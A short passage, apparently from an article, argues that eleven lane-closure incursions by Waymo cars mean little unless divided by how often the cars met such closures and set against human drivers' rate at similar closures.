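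A more informative measure would divide the failures by the number of times the cars faced the situation. Eleven incursions would be a rate of about one in 9,000 if Waymo's cars passed 100,000 lane closures in the autumn, but about one in 90 if they passed only 1,000. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, so a fair comparison would also need their rate at similar closures.
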